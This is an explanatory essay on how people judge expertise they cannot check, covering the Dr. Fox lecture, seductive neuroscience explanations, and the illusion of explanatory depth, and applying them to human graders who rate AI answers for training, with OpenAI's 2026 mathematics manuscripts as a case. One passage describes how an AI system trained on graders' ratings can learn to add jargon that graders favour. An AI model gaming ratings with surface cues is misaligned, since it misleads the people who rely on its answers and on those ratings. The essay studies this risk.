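# Technical jargon, the Dr. Fox effect and seductive explanations: how people judge expertise they lack

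## How people judge answers they cannot check

People often have to accept or reject a technical claim without the training to check it. A juror who hears two engineers disagree about why a bridge fell, for example, must decide which one to believe. Since the early 1970s, psychologists have run experiments on how people judge such claims. Much of this work studies features that may have little to do with whether an answer is right, such as a confident delivery, a sentence about the brain, or a specialist's vocabulary. The subject now has practical importance because companies train AI systems partly on ratings from people, some of whom rate answers they could not have written or checked.

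A recent case comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The results came from an unreleased model, and the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

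Very few people can tell whether that is so, and the writing does not help them. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, said in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague had tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Both men were reacting to how the papers read, not to errors in them.

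For some of the results, OpenAI supplied a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step. The share is roughly 42% of the main results according to OpenAI's notes, cited in *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), and about a third according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Quanta describes the aim of formal proof as "to remove expertise and persuasion from the picture". A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but this is much less work than checking the proof. One manuscript, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, runs to 199 pages, while Leech and colleagues count nine lines in its formal statement. When they wrote, four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed the match for the collection as a whole. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026)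 reports a mismatch in an earlier OpenAI proof, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean code does not correspond to the written paper, though Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem.

The proofs without Lean versions are more doubtful. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's concession at release that some of them "could have issues". A day later the company withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended. Another 14 needed repairs. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the proofs to be right or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI checking tool called OSVerify later found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on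 central problems. Some of these preprints may be among the 722. Outside experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal reviewers had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision.

### How ratings train AI systems

Graders are the people who matter most here. They rate or compare AI answers, and developers use their judgments to train or evaluate the system. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. The researchers then trained a reward model, a second network that takes a question and an answer and returns a score, r. Under the usual formula, the probability that a grader prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). This probability is 50% if the scores are equal and 73% if A's score is one point higher. Training adjusts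 the network until its predictions fit the graders' choices as well as possible.

In the last step, the developer trains the AI system. The system answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. People never read most of these answers. The score r is based on graders' choices, so it reflects correctness only as far as graders could detect it. If graders tend to pick the answer with more technical vocabulary, the reward model can learn to score vocabulary, and the AI system can learn to use more of it. Developers can do without human opinion when a program can check the result, as Lean does for a proof, but many questions have no such program.

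### The novice's problem

The philosopher Alvin Goldman described the general problem in "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001). His novice faces two people who both claim expertise but disagree, and he has no opinion on the subject that he trusts enough to decide between them. Reading their arguments more closely may not help, because the arguments rest on statements within the field whose truth he cannot determine. Goldman calls these statements esoteric, and the ones the novice can check exoteric.

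Goldman distinguishes two ways an argument can justify a listener's belief. A listener has direct argumentative justification for a conclusion when they have grounds to accept the premises and see that the premises support it. A novice usually cannot assess the argument this way, but can still observe how the experts argue. If one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, the novice may infer that the first knows more. The novice is then using the argument as a sign of the speaker's competence, which Goldman calls indirect argumentative justification. Goldman was wary of this inference because quick, smooth replies may come from coaching or practice in debate.

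Specialists can end up in a similar position. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI proof, separate from the 722 manuscripts, that the equations of Yang–Mills theory in particle physics are mathematically sound. A committee of five physicists accepted it in November, though they said of the 1,147-page written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They could not settle by reading whether the proof was correct, so they checked that the Lean version addressed the right problem.

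Besides the arguments themselves, Goldman lists four sources of evidence for the novice: the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the experts by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a second expert's agreement adds evidence beyond the first expert's opinion only if the second is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. A disciple who believes whatever the master believes is certain to agree with the master in either case, so the disciple's agreement adds no evidence, and neither does that of a hundred more disciples.

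*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a case in which related models may have shared blind spots. GPT-6 Pro, an OpenAI model, repaired an earlier proof of a conjecture in representation theory. Three reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, also from OpenAI, then found nothing wrong, but OSVerify caught an error that broke the proof. If the models did share blind spots, their three clean reviews were much weaker evidence than three independent reviews would have been.

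Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best source, because claims that only experts can assess sometimes become checkable by anyone. Hardly anyone can calculate an eclipse, but anyone standing in the right place on the right day can see whether it happens. Novices rarely get to check a mathematical proof this way. When OpenAI posted attempts at ten research problems in February 2026, it noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness there is "hard to establish without expert review". Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts later judged one of the attempts incorrect, although the company had been confident in it. A track record must also include failures. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems to get results on 372, according to figures in Leech and colleagues, and Sutherland wants the company to publish the ones it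 could not solve. Even then, novices would learn only how often the model produces a claimed proof, when they need to know how often those proofs are correct.

A grader often has less evidence than Goldman's novice. The two answers commonly come from the same AI system, so they have the same credentials, interests and track record behind them and differ only in their text. The grader also has no other expert's opinion unless they look something up. A grader who cannot follow the text as an argument has only its surface cues, which are features a person can notice without knowing whether the answer is right, such as technical vocabulary, length or a formula.

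### The illusion of explanatory depth

Graders who try to follow the argument may misjudge how well they understand it. In "The misunderstood limits of folk science" (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people, mostly Yale students, to rate on a seven-point scale how well they understood the workings of everyday devices such as a zipper, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how a few of the devices work and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, and stayed low after a diagnostic question, such as how to pick the lock. They rated their new understanding higher after reading an expert's explanation, so the exercise had not simply lowered their confidence in general.

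Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overrating the illusion of explanatory depth. It was strong for devices and natural phenomena, weaker for facts such as the capitals of countries, and roughly absent for procedures and the plots of films. They argue that people mistake what they could work out by looking at an object for what they already know, and mistake knowing what a part does for knowing how it does it. People also seldom have to explain anything fully in everyday life, so they don't notice the gaps. Fernbach and colleagues (2013) found a similar drop when they asked people to explain how political policies would work.

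These experiments measured how people rate their own knowledge, so applying them to ratings of somebody else's answer is an inference, though a fairly natural one. A grader who reads a fluent account of a lock and feels that it makes sense has had no chance to discover what is missing. Writing out how the lock works before scoring would give the grader that chance, though it would take extra time.

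### Discrimination and generosity

Ratings can rise for two different reasons, and only one of them means that the grader has become worse at the job. Generosity is how readily a grader accepts answers of any kind. Discrimination is how well the grader tells good answers from bad ones. Psychologists often measure discrimination with d′ ("d prime"), which comes from signal detection theory. Suppose that every answer leaves the grader with some impression of quality, and that the grader accepts any answer whose impression clears a fixed bar. The impressions scatter in a bell curve around one average for correct answers and around a lower average for wrong ones, with equal spread. Then d′ is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. An experimenter can compute it from two acceptance rates:

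d′ = z(share of correct answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left, so z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.80) = 0.84. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Plain answers | With jargon, case 1 | With jargon, case 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers accepted | 80% | 85% | 91% |
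| Wrong answers accepted | 30% | 55% | 49% |
| All answers accepted, if half are correct | 55% | 70% | 70% |
| d′ | 1.37 | 0.91 | 1.37 |
| Correct answer chosen from a pair in the same style | 83% | 74% | 83% |

For the plain answers, d′ is 0.84 − (−0.52), or about 1.37 when calculated from unrounded values. In case 1 it is 1.04 − 0.13, or 0.91. This is masking, because the jargon has helped the wrong answers far more than the correct ones and made the two harder to tell apart. In case 2 the grader accepts answers more readily but discriminates as well as before. Overall acceptance rises from 55% to 70% in both cases, so average ratings alone cannot distinguish them. The experimenter needs to test both correct and wrong answers, each with and without the jargon.

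The last row of the table follows from d′ under the same assumptions and is the closest to a grader's comparisons. Case 2 has a problem that this row does not show. Suppose that jargon adds the same half a standard deviation to the impression made by any answer that contains it. This does no harm when both answers in a pair contain jargon, but when only the wrong answer does, the grader picks the correct one about 73% of the time instead of 83%.

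### Delivery, irrelevant science, jargon and meaningless statements

Experimenters have studied four things that are easily confused. Delivery is a speaker's manner, such as warmth, humour and pace. The famous example is the Dr. Fox lecture, in which an actor gave an entertaining talk with almost no content. Irrelevant science is information, typically about the brain, that an experimenter adds to an explanation but that doesn't help explain anything. Jargon is specialist vocabulary that most outsiders cannot define, and an experimenter can substitute it for ordinary words without changing the content. Meaningless statements have the grammar and vocabulary of a deep or scientific claim but are put together without regard to meaning.

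What counts as a mistake differs among the four cases. Someone who finds a meaningless statement profound sees meaning that its maker did not put there. An irrelevant sentence about the brain does not improve an explanation, so the mistake is to rate the explanation higher with the sentence than without it. A listener who rates a lively lecture highly as teaching could be right, because the delivery may help an audience pay attention and learn. Jargon is the hardest case to score, because real specialists use it, and a reader who takes it as a sign of knowledge may be reasoning well from the little evidence they have.

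## The Dr. Fox lecture and what it showed

In 1970 Michael Fox, an actor who knew nothing about game theory, gave a nonsensical one-hour talk called "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education" to a group of psychiatrists, psychologists and other health educators at the University of Southern California School of Medicine. The organisers introduced him as Dr. Myron L. Fox of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine. According to the statistics magazine Significance, they presented him as a pupil of the mathematician John von Neumann and an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. The audience questioned him for half an hour and then praised him on a questionnaire.

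Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly staged the lecture and published the results in 1973. Farnam Street quotes their hypothesis that experienced educators could "feel satisfied that they have learned" from irrelevant, contradictory and meaningless content. The script came from a *Scientific American* article on game theory for lay readers. Fox kept some of its phrases but not the reasoning that connected them. The team coached him to use plenty of "double talk, neologisms, non sequiturs, and contradictory statements", and to add jokes and references to unrelated subjects. According to Knight's *The Dr. Fox Effect* (1977), they contrived the discussion period in the same way.

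Fifty-five people in three audiences took part. One reader of the original paper lists them in an online discussion, *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*: 11 people at a teacher-training conference, 11 mental health educators, and 33 educators and administrators on a graduate course in the philosophy of education. Only the first audience saw Fox in person, and the other two watched a film of him, according to *Forførende entusiasme* (Strømsø, 2016), a Norwegian review of forty years of research on the lecture.

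Afterwards everyone filled in a questionnaire of mainly yes/no questions. The table lists the yes/no questions with the majority's answer to each. The percentages come from *Significance* and apparently cover only the first audience.

| Question | Majority answer | Said yes, first audience |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did he dwell upon the obvious? | No | |
| Did he seem interested in his subject? | Yes | |
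| Did he use enough examples to clarify his material? | Yes | |
| Did he present his material in a well-organized form? | Yes | 90% |
| Did he stimulate your thinking? | Yes | 100% |
| Did he put his material across in an interesting way? | Yes | 90% |
| Have you read any of this speaker's publications? | No | |

Kurtz (2014), in *Reevaluating 'Dr. Fox Effect,' Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*, writes that nine listeners claimed to have read publications by the fictitious Dr. Fox. That number may be a percentage, which would mean one person in an audience of eleven.

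The 1973 study had no control group and no test, though some popular retellings say that a control group heard a real scientist and did better on a test. Ware, who had helped run the study, and Reed Williams discuss it in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"* (1974). They mention no control lecture and state that the 1973 team did not measure what listeners had learned. Kurtz also contrasts the original with a later replication that had control groups. The retellings seem to mix the first study with later experiments, in which researchers compared several lectures and gave tests. Few of the academics who cite the lecture have seen it. Mikhail Simkin, who studies how researchers copy citations from one another, wrote to 70 authors who had cited the 1973 paper. Kurtz reports that five of the 48 who replied had watched the film.

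### What the 1973 study could not separate

Fox was lively and warm, and he told jokes. He also had impressive but invented credentials, used technical-sounding words his listeners did not know, and spoke on a subject outside their field. Any of these might have raised his ratings, and some might have lowered them. To separate their effects, the researchers would have needed at least one more lecture that differed from the first in a single respect, such as the same script read in a monotone. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the jargon helped Fox or whether his charm made up for it.

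The study also didn't include a sensible lecture delivered with the same charm. Listeners might have rated such a lecture much higher than Fox's, so the high ratings for his don't show that content made no difference to them.

The questionnaire made favourable answers likely. People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, a habit called acquiescence bias. Apart from the question about publications, the table has six questions, and "yes" was the favourable answer to five of them, so a listener who answered "yes" to every question would have given Fox a good review.

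Many of the favourable answers may also have been true. Fox did seem interested in his subject and did present it in an interesting way, because an actor had prepared to do that. The reader in *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture* makes this point, and another participant in the discussion thinks only the questions about examples and organisation bear on the content. A listener could answer yes even to "Did he stimulate your thinking?" if the lecture was nonsense, since people may think hard to work out what a speaker means. According to the same discussion, some listeners were still interested in applying game theory to medical education after learning that Fox was a fake.

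Nobody asked the listeners whether they had understood the talk. Armstrong (1980) says that none of them realised it was nonsense, but their written comments suggest that some had trouble following it. Several praised Fox's warm manner and enthusiasm, but one found the talk "too intellectual" and another complained that he "left out relevant examples". A third thought that Fox had missed "the last few phrases", which would have tied his ideas together. These three noticed that something was missing, but they seem to have assumed that the talk had a coherent argument and that either they had missed part of it or Fox had left part of it out.

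Naftulin and colleagues concluded that students' satisfaction with their learning "may represent little more than the illusion of having learned". This went beyond their data, because they had asked whether the lecturer was interesting and organised but not whether anyone felt they had learned something. Ware accepted the criticism, and wrote with Williams that it was impossible to know from the 1973 results whether such an illusion had occurred.

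### Experiments that varied delivery and content separately

Before the Dr. Fox lecture, Carpenter and Haddan had suggested a better experiment, in which researchers would vary the amount of information and the emotional delivery independently. Ware and Williams cite an anecdote from Carpenter and Haddan about a speaker who talked in confident generalities on a topic he did not know. Students applauded him and many wanted him back, though they later admitted they could not recall anything informative he had said. Coats and Smidchens had varied only the delivery, by having lecturers present one script word for word with more or less animation. Listeners learned more from the animated versions, but the researchers did not ask them to rate the teaching.

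Ware and Williams combined the two ideas in late 1973 and published the experiment again in a medical education journal in 1975. They hired Michael Fox to record six lectures on the biochemistry of memory. The fullest script made 26 substantive points, the middle one 14 and the thinnest four. They replaced the missing points with details of experiments without the results, unrelated stories, previews of the lecture, and circular discussions of unimportant ideas. Fox delivered each script once with enthusiasm, humour and friendliness and once without. Nobody introduced him, so he had no credentials to rely on. The researchers divided three university classes at random into six groups and showed each group one recording. The 207 students in the analysis then rated the lecture on 18 items and took a 26-question multiple-choice test, which covered all the points in the fullest script.

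| | 26 points | 14 points | 4 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean test score, expressive delivery | 12.5 | 10.9 | 9.5 |
| Mean test score, flat delivery | 9.5 | 7.7 | 8.4 |
| Mean rating, expressive delivery | 58.0 | 59.1 | 53.9 |
| Mean rating, flat delivery | 48.7 | 35.5 | 34.4 |

Both content and delivery raised test scores. Students who watched an expressive lecture got between one and three more answers right than students who watched a flat version of the same script, and delivery accounted for more of the variation in scores than content did. An expressive lecture with four points produced the same average score as a flat one with 26. Much of the score after the four-point lecture must have come from guessing and earlier knowledge, since the lecture covered only a few of the answers. Ware and Williams could not tell whether the lively delivery had helped students learn or had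 motivated them to try harder on the test.

The ratings, however, depended less on content when the delivery was expressive. With flat delivery, students rated the fullest lecture about 14 points, or roughly 1.1 standard deviations, above the thinnest. With expressive delivery, the gap was about four points, or 0.3 standard deviations, which was small enough to be chance. Expressive delivery masked the difference in content by adding about 20 points to the thinnest lecture's rating but only about nine to the fullest's. The thin expressive lecture scored slightly above the full flat one, although this difference was not statistically significant.

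However, each student saw only one lecture and so had nothing to compare it with. A student who watched a lecture with 26 points right after one with four might easily have noticed the difference, even with a charming speaker. The results therefore apply to people who score one thing at a time and may not carry over to people who compare two.

The follow-ups, which Strømsø reviews, mostly changed the students' reasons for paying attention. Williams and Ware (1976) offered students money for correct answers on the test. Half knew about the money before the lecture, and half learned of it only after watching and rating the lecture. Expressive delivery was no longer associated with higher test scores, though students still rated the expressive lecturer well whatever he covered. In 1977, Williams and Ware showed students two lectures on different topics by the same lecturer, since real students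 usually hear a teacher more than once before rating him. The results roughly matched the original pattern.

Meier and Feldhusen (1979) used the same recordings but told some students that their ratings would affect the lecturer's promotion and others that he would use them to improve. The stated purpose made no difference to the ratings. Students rated the expressive lecturer higher on every aspect of teaching in the questionnaire, including those unrelated to enthusiasm, while content affected only the ratings of his ability to explain.

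Perry, Abrami and Leventhal (1979) found much less of a Dr. Fox effect. They replaced the actor with a real professor, who lectured on a topic from the students' own field. The students rated the lecture and took a test straight away, then did both again a week later. In between, they could read about the topic, and half of them had heard that doing well on the second test could earn them course credit. The effect appeared in only one of four groups, the students who had a chance of credit but had not studied the reading. Strømsø calls the results hard to interpret, and it is not obvious why the effect appeared only in that group.

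### Effects on ratings and effects on learning

Ware and Williams had combined the 18 rating items into a single total, so a student who rated the lecturer high on enthusiasm and low on knowledge could give the same total as one who did the opposite. In 1982 Herbert Marsh and Ware reanalysed the data to see which items rose and fell together. They found at least five groups of items, including separate ones for enthusiasm, organisation and the lecturer's knowledge.

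According to Strømsø, the effect of the lecturer's delivery depended on whether students expected a reward. Among those who did not, delivery affected both ratings and test scores. Among those who did, only content affected both. Content changed how knowledgeable they thought he was, while delivery changed little besides their rating of his enthusiasm, and it is reasonable to rate a more enthusiastic lecturer as more enthusiastic. On this reading, part of the original effect came from adding up answers to different questions, and the rest depended on an audience with little reason to care about the content.

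That is a serious limit on the Dr. Fox effect, but it doesn't eliminate it. The students in the first experiment were ordinary, and many people rate things without any reward for getting them right. The 1976 experiment also found that ratings of an expressive lecturer were insensitive to content, because it used a total where Marsh and Ware used separate scales. A total doesn't show which of the separate judgments has changed.

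Abrami, Leventhal and Perry (1982) combined twelve studies of this kind. Across them, expressive delivery had a substantial effect on ratings and a much smaller one on test scores, and the reverse was true of content. In the first experiment by Ware and Williams, unusually, delivery had affected test scores more than content had, but the combined results gave more support to that experiment's main finding about ratings.

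These averages need careful interpretation because the size of an effect depends on how much the experimenter varies its cause. Abrami and colleagues point out that most lecturers fall somewhere between an actor playing to the camera and the same actor trying to be dull. Less extreme deliveries would probably have had a smaller effect on ratings. The same applies to content, since few real lecturers leave out 22 of 26 points. The experiments show that delivery and content can each have an effect, but they don't show how much of the difference between two real teachers' ratings comes from either.

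Students do seem to learn somewhat more from enthusiastic teachers in ordinary courses. Strømsø cites a review by Feldman of 32 studies, in which the average correlation between students' ratings of a teacher's enthusiasm and the students' results was 0.27. That corresponds to about 7% of the variation in results, and the enthusiasm may not have caused it. One plausible explanation is that an animated speaker keeps people listening, so they remember more of what they hear. This fits an experiment by Towler and Dipboye (2001), in which people who heard an expressive and well-organised lecturer did better than others on memory questions, but not on problems that required them to use the material.

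Entertaining material can also impair learning. Harp and Maslich (2005) added facts to a lecture on how lightning forms, such as how many people it injures each year and that swimmers and golfers are at risk. Students who heard these additions remembered and understood the explanation less well. Fox's original lecture combined a lively manner with a lot of diverting material. In a lecture with something to teach, the two might have had opposite effects on learning, yet both could have contributed to a favourable rating.

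### The original video, forty years later

Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad (2014) finally raised the missing question about learning in a replication, *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*. They showed the original film to several groups of university students and used the original questionnaire, then changed it in various ways to see whether the high ratings would go away. Both had reasons to doubt the 1973 research. Babad had cited the paper for years without having seen the film, and he changed his mind about the research when he saw it.

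In the variations Kurtz describes, some students answered on six-point scales instead of yes or no. Others saw questions reworded from positive to negative, so that agreeing with everything would have meant criticising the lecture. Some read a warning that people tend to agree with any statement put to them, and were asked to resist this. The researchers also removed the introduction that presented Fox as a world authority, and showed the film to graduate students who had studied game theory. Fox received favourable ratings in every case.

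These results answer several of the objections to the 1973 study. The ratings stayed good when the questions were reversed, so acquiescence bias cannot explain them. Students trained in game theory also gave good ratings, so the audience's ignorance of the subject cannot explain them either. Strømsø adds that the students who knew game theory said in conversation that the content was meaningless, though they found Fox engaging and entertaining. Fox also got good ratings without the introduction, although viewers of the film could still tell from the setting that he was supposed to be an expert (a later section covers credentials and technical language as signs of expertise).

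Peer and Babad then asked the students whether they had learned anything, and most said no. Kurtz writes that almost all of them said this, but Strømsø, going through the detailed results, finds that about 30% reported learning something. Peer and Babad concluded that the students enjoyed the lecture but were not seduced into believing they had learned from it. Strømsø's figure suggests that this conclusion was wrong for a sizeable minority. FORRT's *The Doctor Fox Lecture*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records this as the only replication of the 1973 study and classes its outcome as mixed.

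### Why the wording decides the result

It is easy to confuse how much people like a lecture with how much they think they learned from it, or with how much they actually learned. Naftulin and colleagues measured liking but drew a conclusion about perceived learning. Ware and Williams measured liking and actual learning. Their questionnaire also included items such as increased knowledge, but they reported only the total score, which hid any difference between these items and the rest. Peer and Babad measured liking and perceived learning in the same students and found that the two differed.

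Suppose a student watches the film and fills in both questionnaires. Asked whether Fox put his material across in an interesting way, the student remembers the jokes and gestures and answers yes. Asked whether they learned anything, the student can't think of anything Fox taught them and answers no. Both answers are accurate. But the first questionnaire didn't ask about learning, so anyone who saw only that one would report that a charming fraud had fooled the student, even though the answer on the second suggests that the student saw through him.

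Asking people directly whether they learned something may also change what they notice. In experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth, people rated their own understanding lower after trying to write an explanation. The question "What did you learn?" might have a similar but milder effect, because students have to look for something specific. If so, some of the students who said they had learned nothing might have left with a vague feeling of having learned if nobody had asked. The published results do not show whether this happened, because the only way to measure a feeling of having learned is to ask about it.

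Knight explains the general difficulty by distinguishing three relationships in teaching: between teacher and student, between teacher and content, and between student and content. Ratings of a lecturer's manner mostly reflect the first. Whoever writes a questionnaire decides which relationship the answers describe, as do AI developers when they write questions for graders.

### Fluent instructors

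Asking people about learning may not be enough to keep them from being fooled, though the replication might suggest that it is. In an experiment published a year earlier, *Appearances can be deceiving*, Shana Carpenter and colleagues (2013) showed students one of two short videos in which the same instructor gave the same explanation of why calico cats are nearly always female. In the fluent version she stood upright, kept eye contact and spoke smoothly without notes. In the other she slumped, looked away and read haltingly from notes.

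After the video, the students predicted how much of the explanation they would recall later. Those who had seen the fluent version predicted that they would recall considerably more, but the two groups did not differ significantly on the test. Students also rated the fluent instructor as better prepared and more effective, which is consistent with the Dr. Fox experiments. In a second experiment, Carpenter and colleagues gave students the script to study after the video. Those who had seen the fluent version did not spend significantly less time on it, so any false confidence apparently did not make them study less.

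These results seem to contradict Peer and Babad, whose students mostly knew that they had learned nothing from a very fluent speaker. Both can be right, in part because the two lectures gave students different things to judge. The explanation about cats had real content, and every student learned something from it. But students had trouble predicting how much they would remember, so they could easily have relied on how smoothly the explanation had gone. The Fox lecture contained almost nothing to learn, so a student who looked for a single point and found none could tell that they had learned nothing. Fluency may therefore mislead people more about a lecture with moderate content than about one with none.

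Carpenter and colleagues compared a fluent delivery with a poor one and found that predictions were higher on average for the fluent one, whereas Peer and Babad used a single lively recording and reported how many students thought they had learned something. Suppose 30% of students say so after the lively version and only 10% would have said so after a dull one (the second number is invented). Then most students would have seen through the lecture, as Peer and Babad found, but the lively delivery would still have tripled the number who thought they had learned something. Ruling this out would require a second recording of the same nonsense in a flat voice, followed by the same question about learning.

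## Irrelevant neuroscience and the rating of explanations

A researcher can add one sentence to a written explanation and leave everything else unchanged, which is hard to do with a lecturer. Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008) did this in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*. They described 18 findings from psychology and wrote two explanations for each. The good explanation gave a cause or mechanism and was usually the one that researchers in the field give. The other was circular, restating the finding without giving a cause or mechanism. The team then made a second version of each explanation by adding neuroscience that did not help to explain the finding. Participants rated the explanations from −3 (very unsatisfying) to +3 (very satisfying). These ratings measure how satisfying readers find an explanation, which can differ from how well they understand it.

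Psychologists call one of the 18 findings the curse of knowledge. People read a list of facts, each known to about half the population, and estimated how many others would know them. Those who knew a fact guessed too high. Someone who knew that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might guess that 80% of people knew it, when only 50% did. The good explanation is that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The circular explanation describes the mistakes without giving a reason for them, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know and are much better at judging what they know themselves.

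In the neuroscience versions, both explanations began with the same claim, which attributed the curse to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge, based on brain scans. This sounds like a cause but only names a place in the brain. The claim would have fitted just as well if people had underestimated what others know, so it can't explain why they overestimate it.

The first experiment had 81 novices. Each rated both good and circular explanations, but some novices read only explanations that included neuroscience, and the rest read only explanations without it. The table gives their average ratings.

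| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good explanations | 0.86 | 0.90 | +0.04 |
| Circular explanations | −0.73 | 0.16 | +0.89 |
| Gap between them | 1.59 | 0.74 | −0.85 |

Without neuroscience, novices easily saw that the circular explanations were worse. Adding neuroscience barely changed their ratings of good explanations but raised their ratings of circular ones from unsatisfying to slightly satisfying. The gap shrank by more than half, an effect called masking. Psychologists call the rise in ratings itself the seductive allure effect, whether or not it is larger for bad explanations.

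### Students and experts

Weisberg's team next tested 22 students taking a cognitive neuroscience course, at the start and end of the semester. The students rated both kinds of explanation higher when they contained neuroscience, and the increase was larger for the circular ones. The semester of teaching made no detectable difference, though a group of 22 is too small to rule out a modest one.

Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, suggest that introductory teaching may even strengthen the effect, since these students seemed more attracted to neuroscience than the novices were. However, the comparison is unfair because the students rated explanations both with and without neuroscience, while each novice saw only one kind. Later studies found that the effect tends to be larger when people see both.

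The 48 neuroscience experts in the third experiment reacted differently. They rated circular explanations about the same with or without neuroscience, and they rated good explanations lower when they included neuroscience. These ratings help justify calling the novices' higher ratings a mistake, because experts should have been the most likely to notice if the sentences about the brain had contained something useful.

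This protection seems to be narrow. Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor (2019) still found the effect in scientists from other fields. A chemist may know a great deal about what makes a good explanation in chemistry without knowing whether the frontal lobes are relevant to a question about memory.

### Wording, length and jargon

The results could be due simply to how the original explanations were worded. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues pointed out in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (2015) that adding neuroscience changed the grammar. In the circular explanations without neuroscience, a restatement of the finding came straight after "because", where readers could easily see that it was not a reason. When neuroscience was added, "because" introduced the frontal lobes, and the restatement followed in a separate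 sentence. That change alone might have made readers miss the circularity, whatever they thought about brains. The good explanations were not circular, which would account for their unchanged ratings.

Fernandez-Duque's team therefore left each explanation intact and added the neuroscience in a separate sentence at the end. In their first experiment, 91 undergraduates rated explanations 0.88 points higher on a seven-point scale with this sentence than without it. Good explanations gained about as much as circular ones, both here and in three further experiments, so the neuroscience no longer masked the difference between them. It is quite possible, then, that the masking in 2008 came from the wording.

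Length was another problem, because the 2008 explanations were always longer when they contained neuroscience. In 2015, Weisberg and colleagues shortened some of them and padded others with empty remarks about psychology, so that explanations with and without neuroscience came in both lengths. They gave four of the original findings to 204 undergraduates and 177 online workers. Neuroscience raised the average rating by 0.23 points and extra length raised it by 0.22, independently of each other, so length does not account for the effect of neuroscience. Good explanations scored 0.71 points higher than circular ones.

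The added sentences also contained technical terms, and perhaps any technical terms would have raised the ratings. To test this, the same team wrote one set of explanations with as many specific terms as possible, such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe", and another that mentioned only "brain scans" and a "visual area". Both sets scored higher than explanations without neuroscience and did not differ significantly from each other, so mentioning the brain was enough without the specific terms. The comparison with no neuroscience is weaker because the researchers reused ratings from the earlier experiment instead of assigning new participants to that condition.

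### Choosing between two explanations

In another of the 2015 experiments, people chose between a good and a circular explanation of the same finding, or said the two were equal. Someone who picked at random would have chosen the good one a third of the time.

| Which explanations contained neuroscience | Good explanation chosen |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 63.5% |
| Both | 72.0% |
| Only the circular one | 51.7% |

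The researchers read the last row as evidence that neuroscience disguises bad explanations. The row above it does not fit this reading well. If neuroscience made circularity harder to see, people should have done worse when both explanations contained neuroscience than when neither did, but they did at least as well. A simpler account is that neuroscience makes any explanation somewhat more attractive. This would not affect people's choices when both explanations contain it, but would make them choose wrongly more often when only the worse one does. On this account, people would choose correctly most often when only the good explanation contained neuroscience, but the experiment had no such pairs.

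The irrelevant neuroscience mainly misled the undergraduates. The online workers chose the good explanation about as often when only the circular one mentioned the brain as when neither did. In their written reasons, undergraduates were also more likely than the online workers to count neuroscience in an explanation's favour. One participant found an explanation more factual "because it is talking about brain parts and stuff". Others saw the problem, including an undergraduate who objected that naming the frontal lobes "just states where the processing is occurring".

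For one finding, about similarities between seeing objects and imagining them, the good and circular explanations differed by a few words. About twice as many people called them equal as for the other findings, and several wrote that both meant the same thing. Some of the failures to tell good explanations from bad ones in this research may therefore have occurred because the explanations were too similar.

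### Whether any science would do

Fernandez-Duque's team also asked whether readers respond to neuroscience in particular or to scientific filler in general. They wrote irrelevant sentences from the social sciences and from a mixture of genetics, biology, physics, mathematics and computing. For a finding about mentally rotating objects, for example, the neuroscience sentence reported activity in the parietal and occipital lobes. The social science sentence linked the perception of complex objects to how industrialised a society is, and the natural science sentence linked performance to variants of a gene. The table gives the differences in average rating on the seven-point scale.

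| Comparison | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
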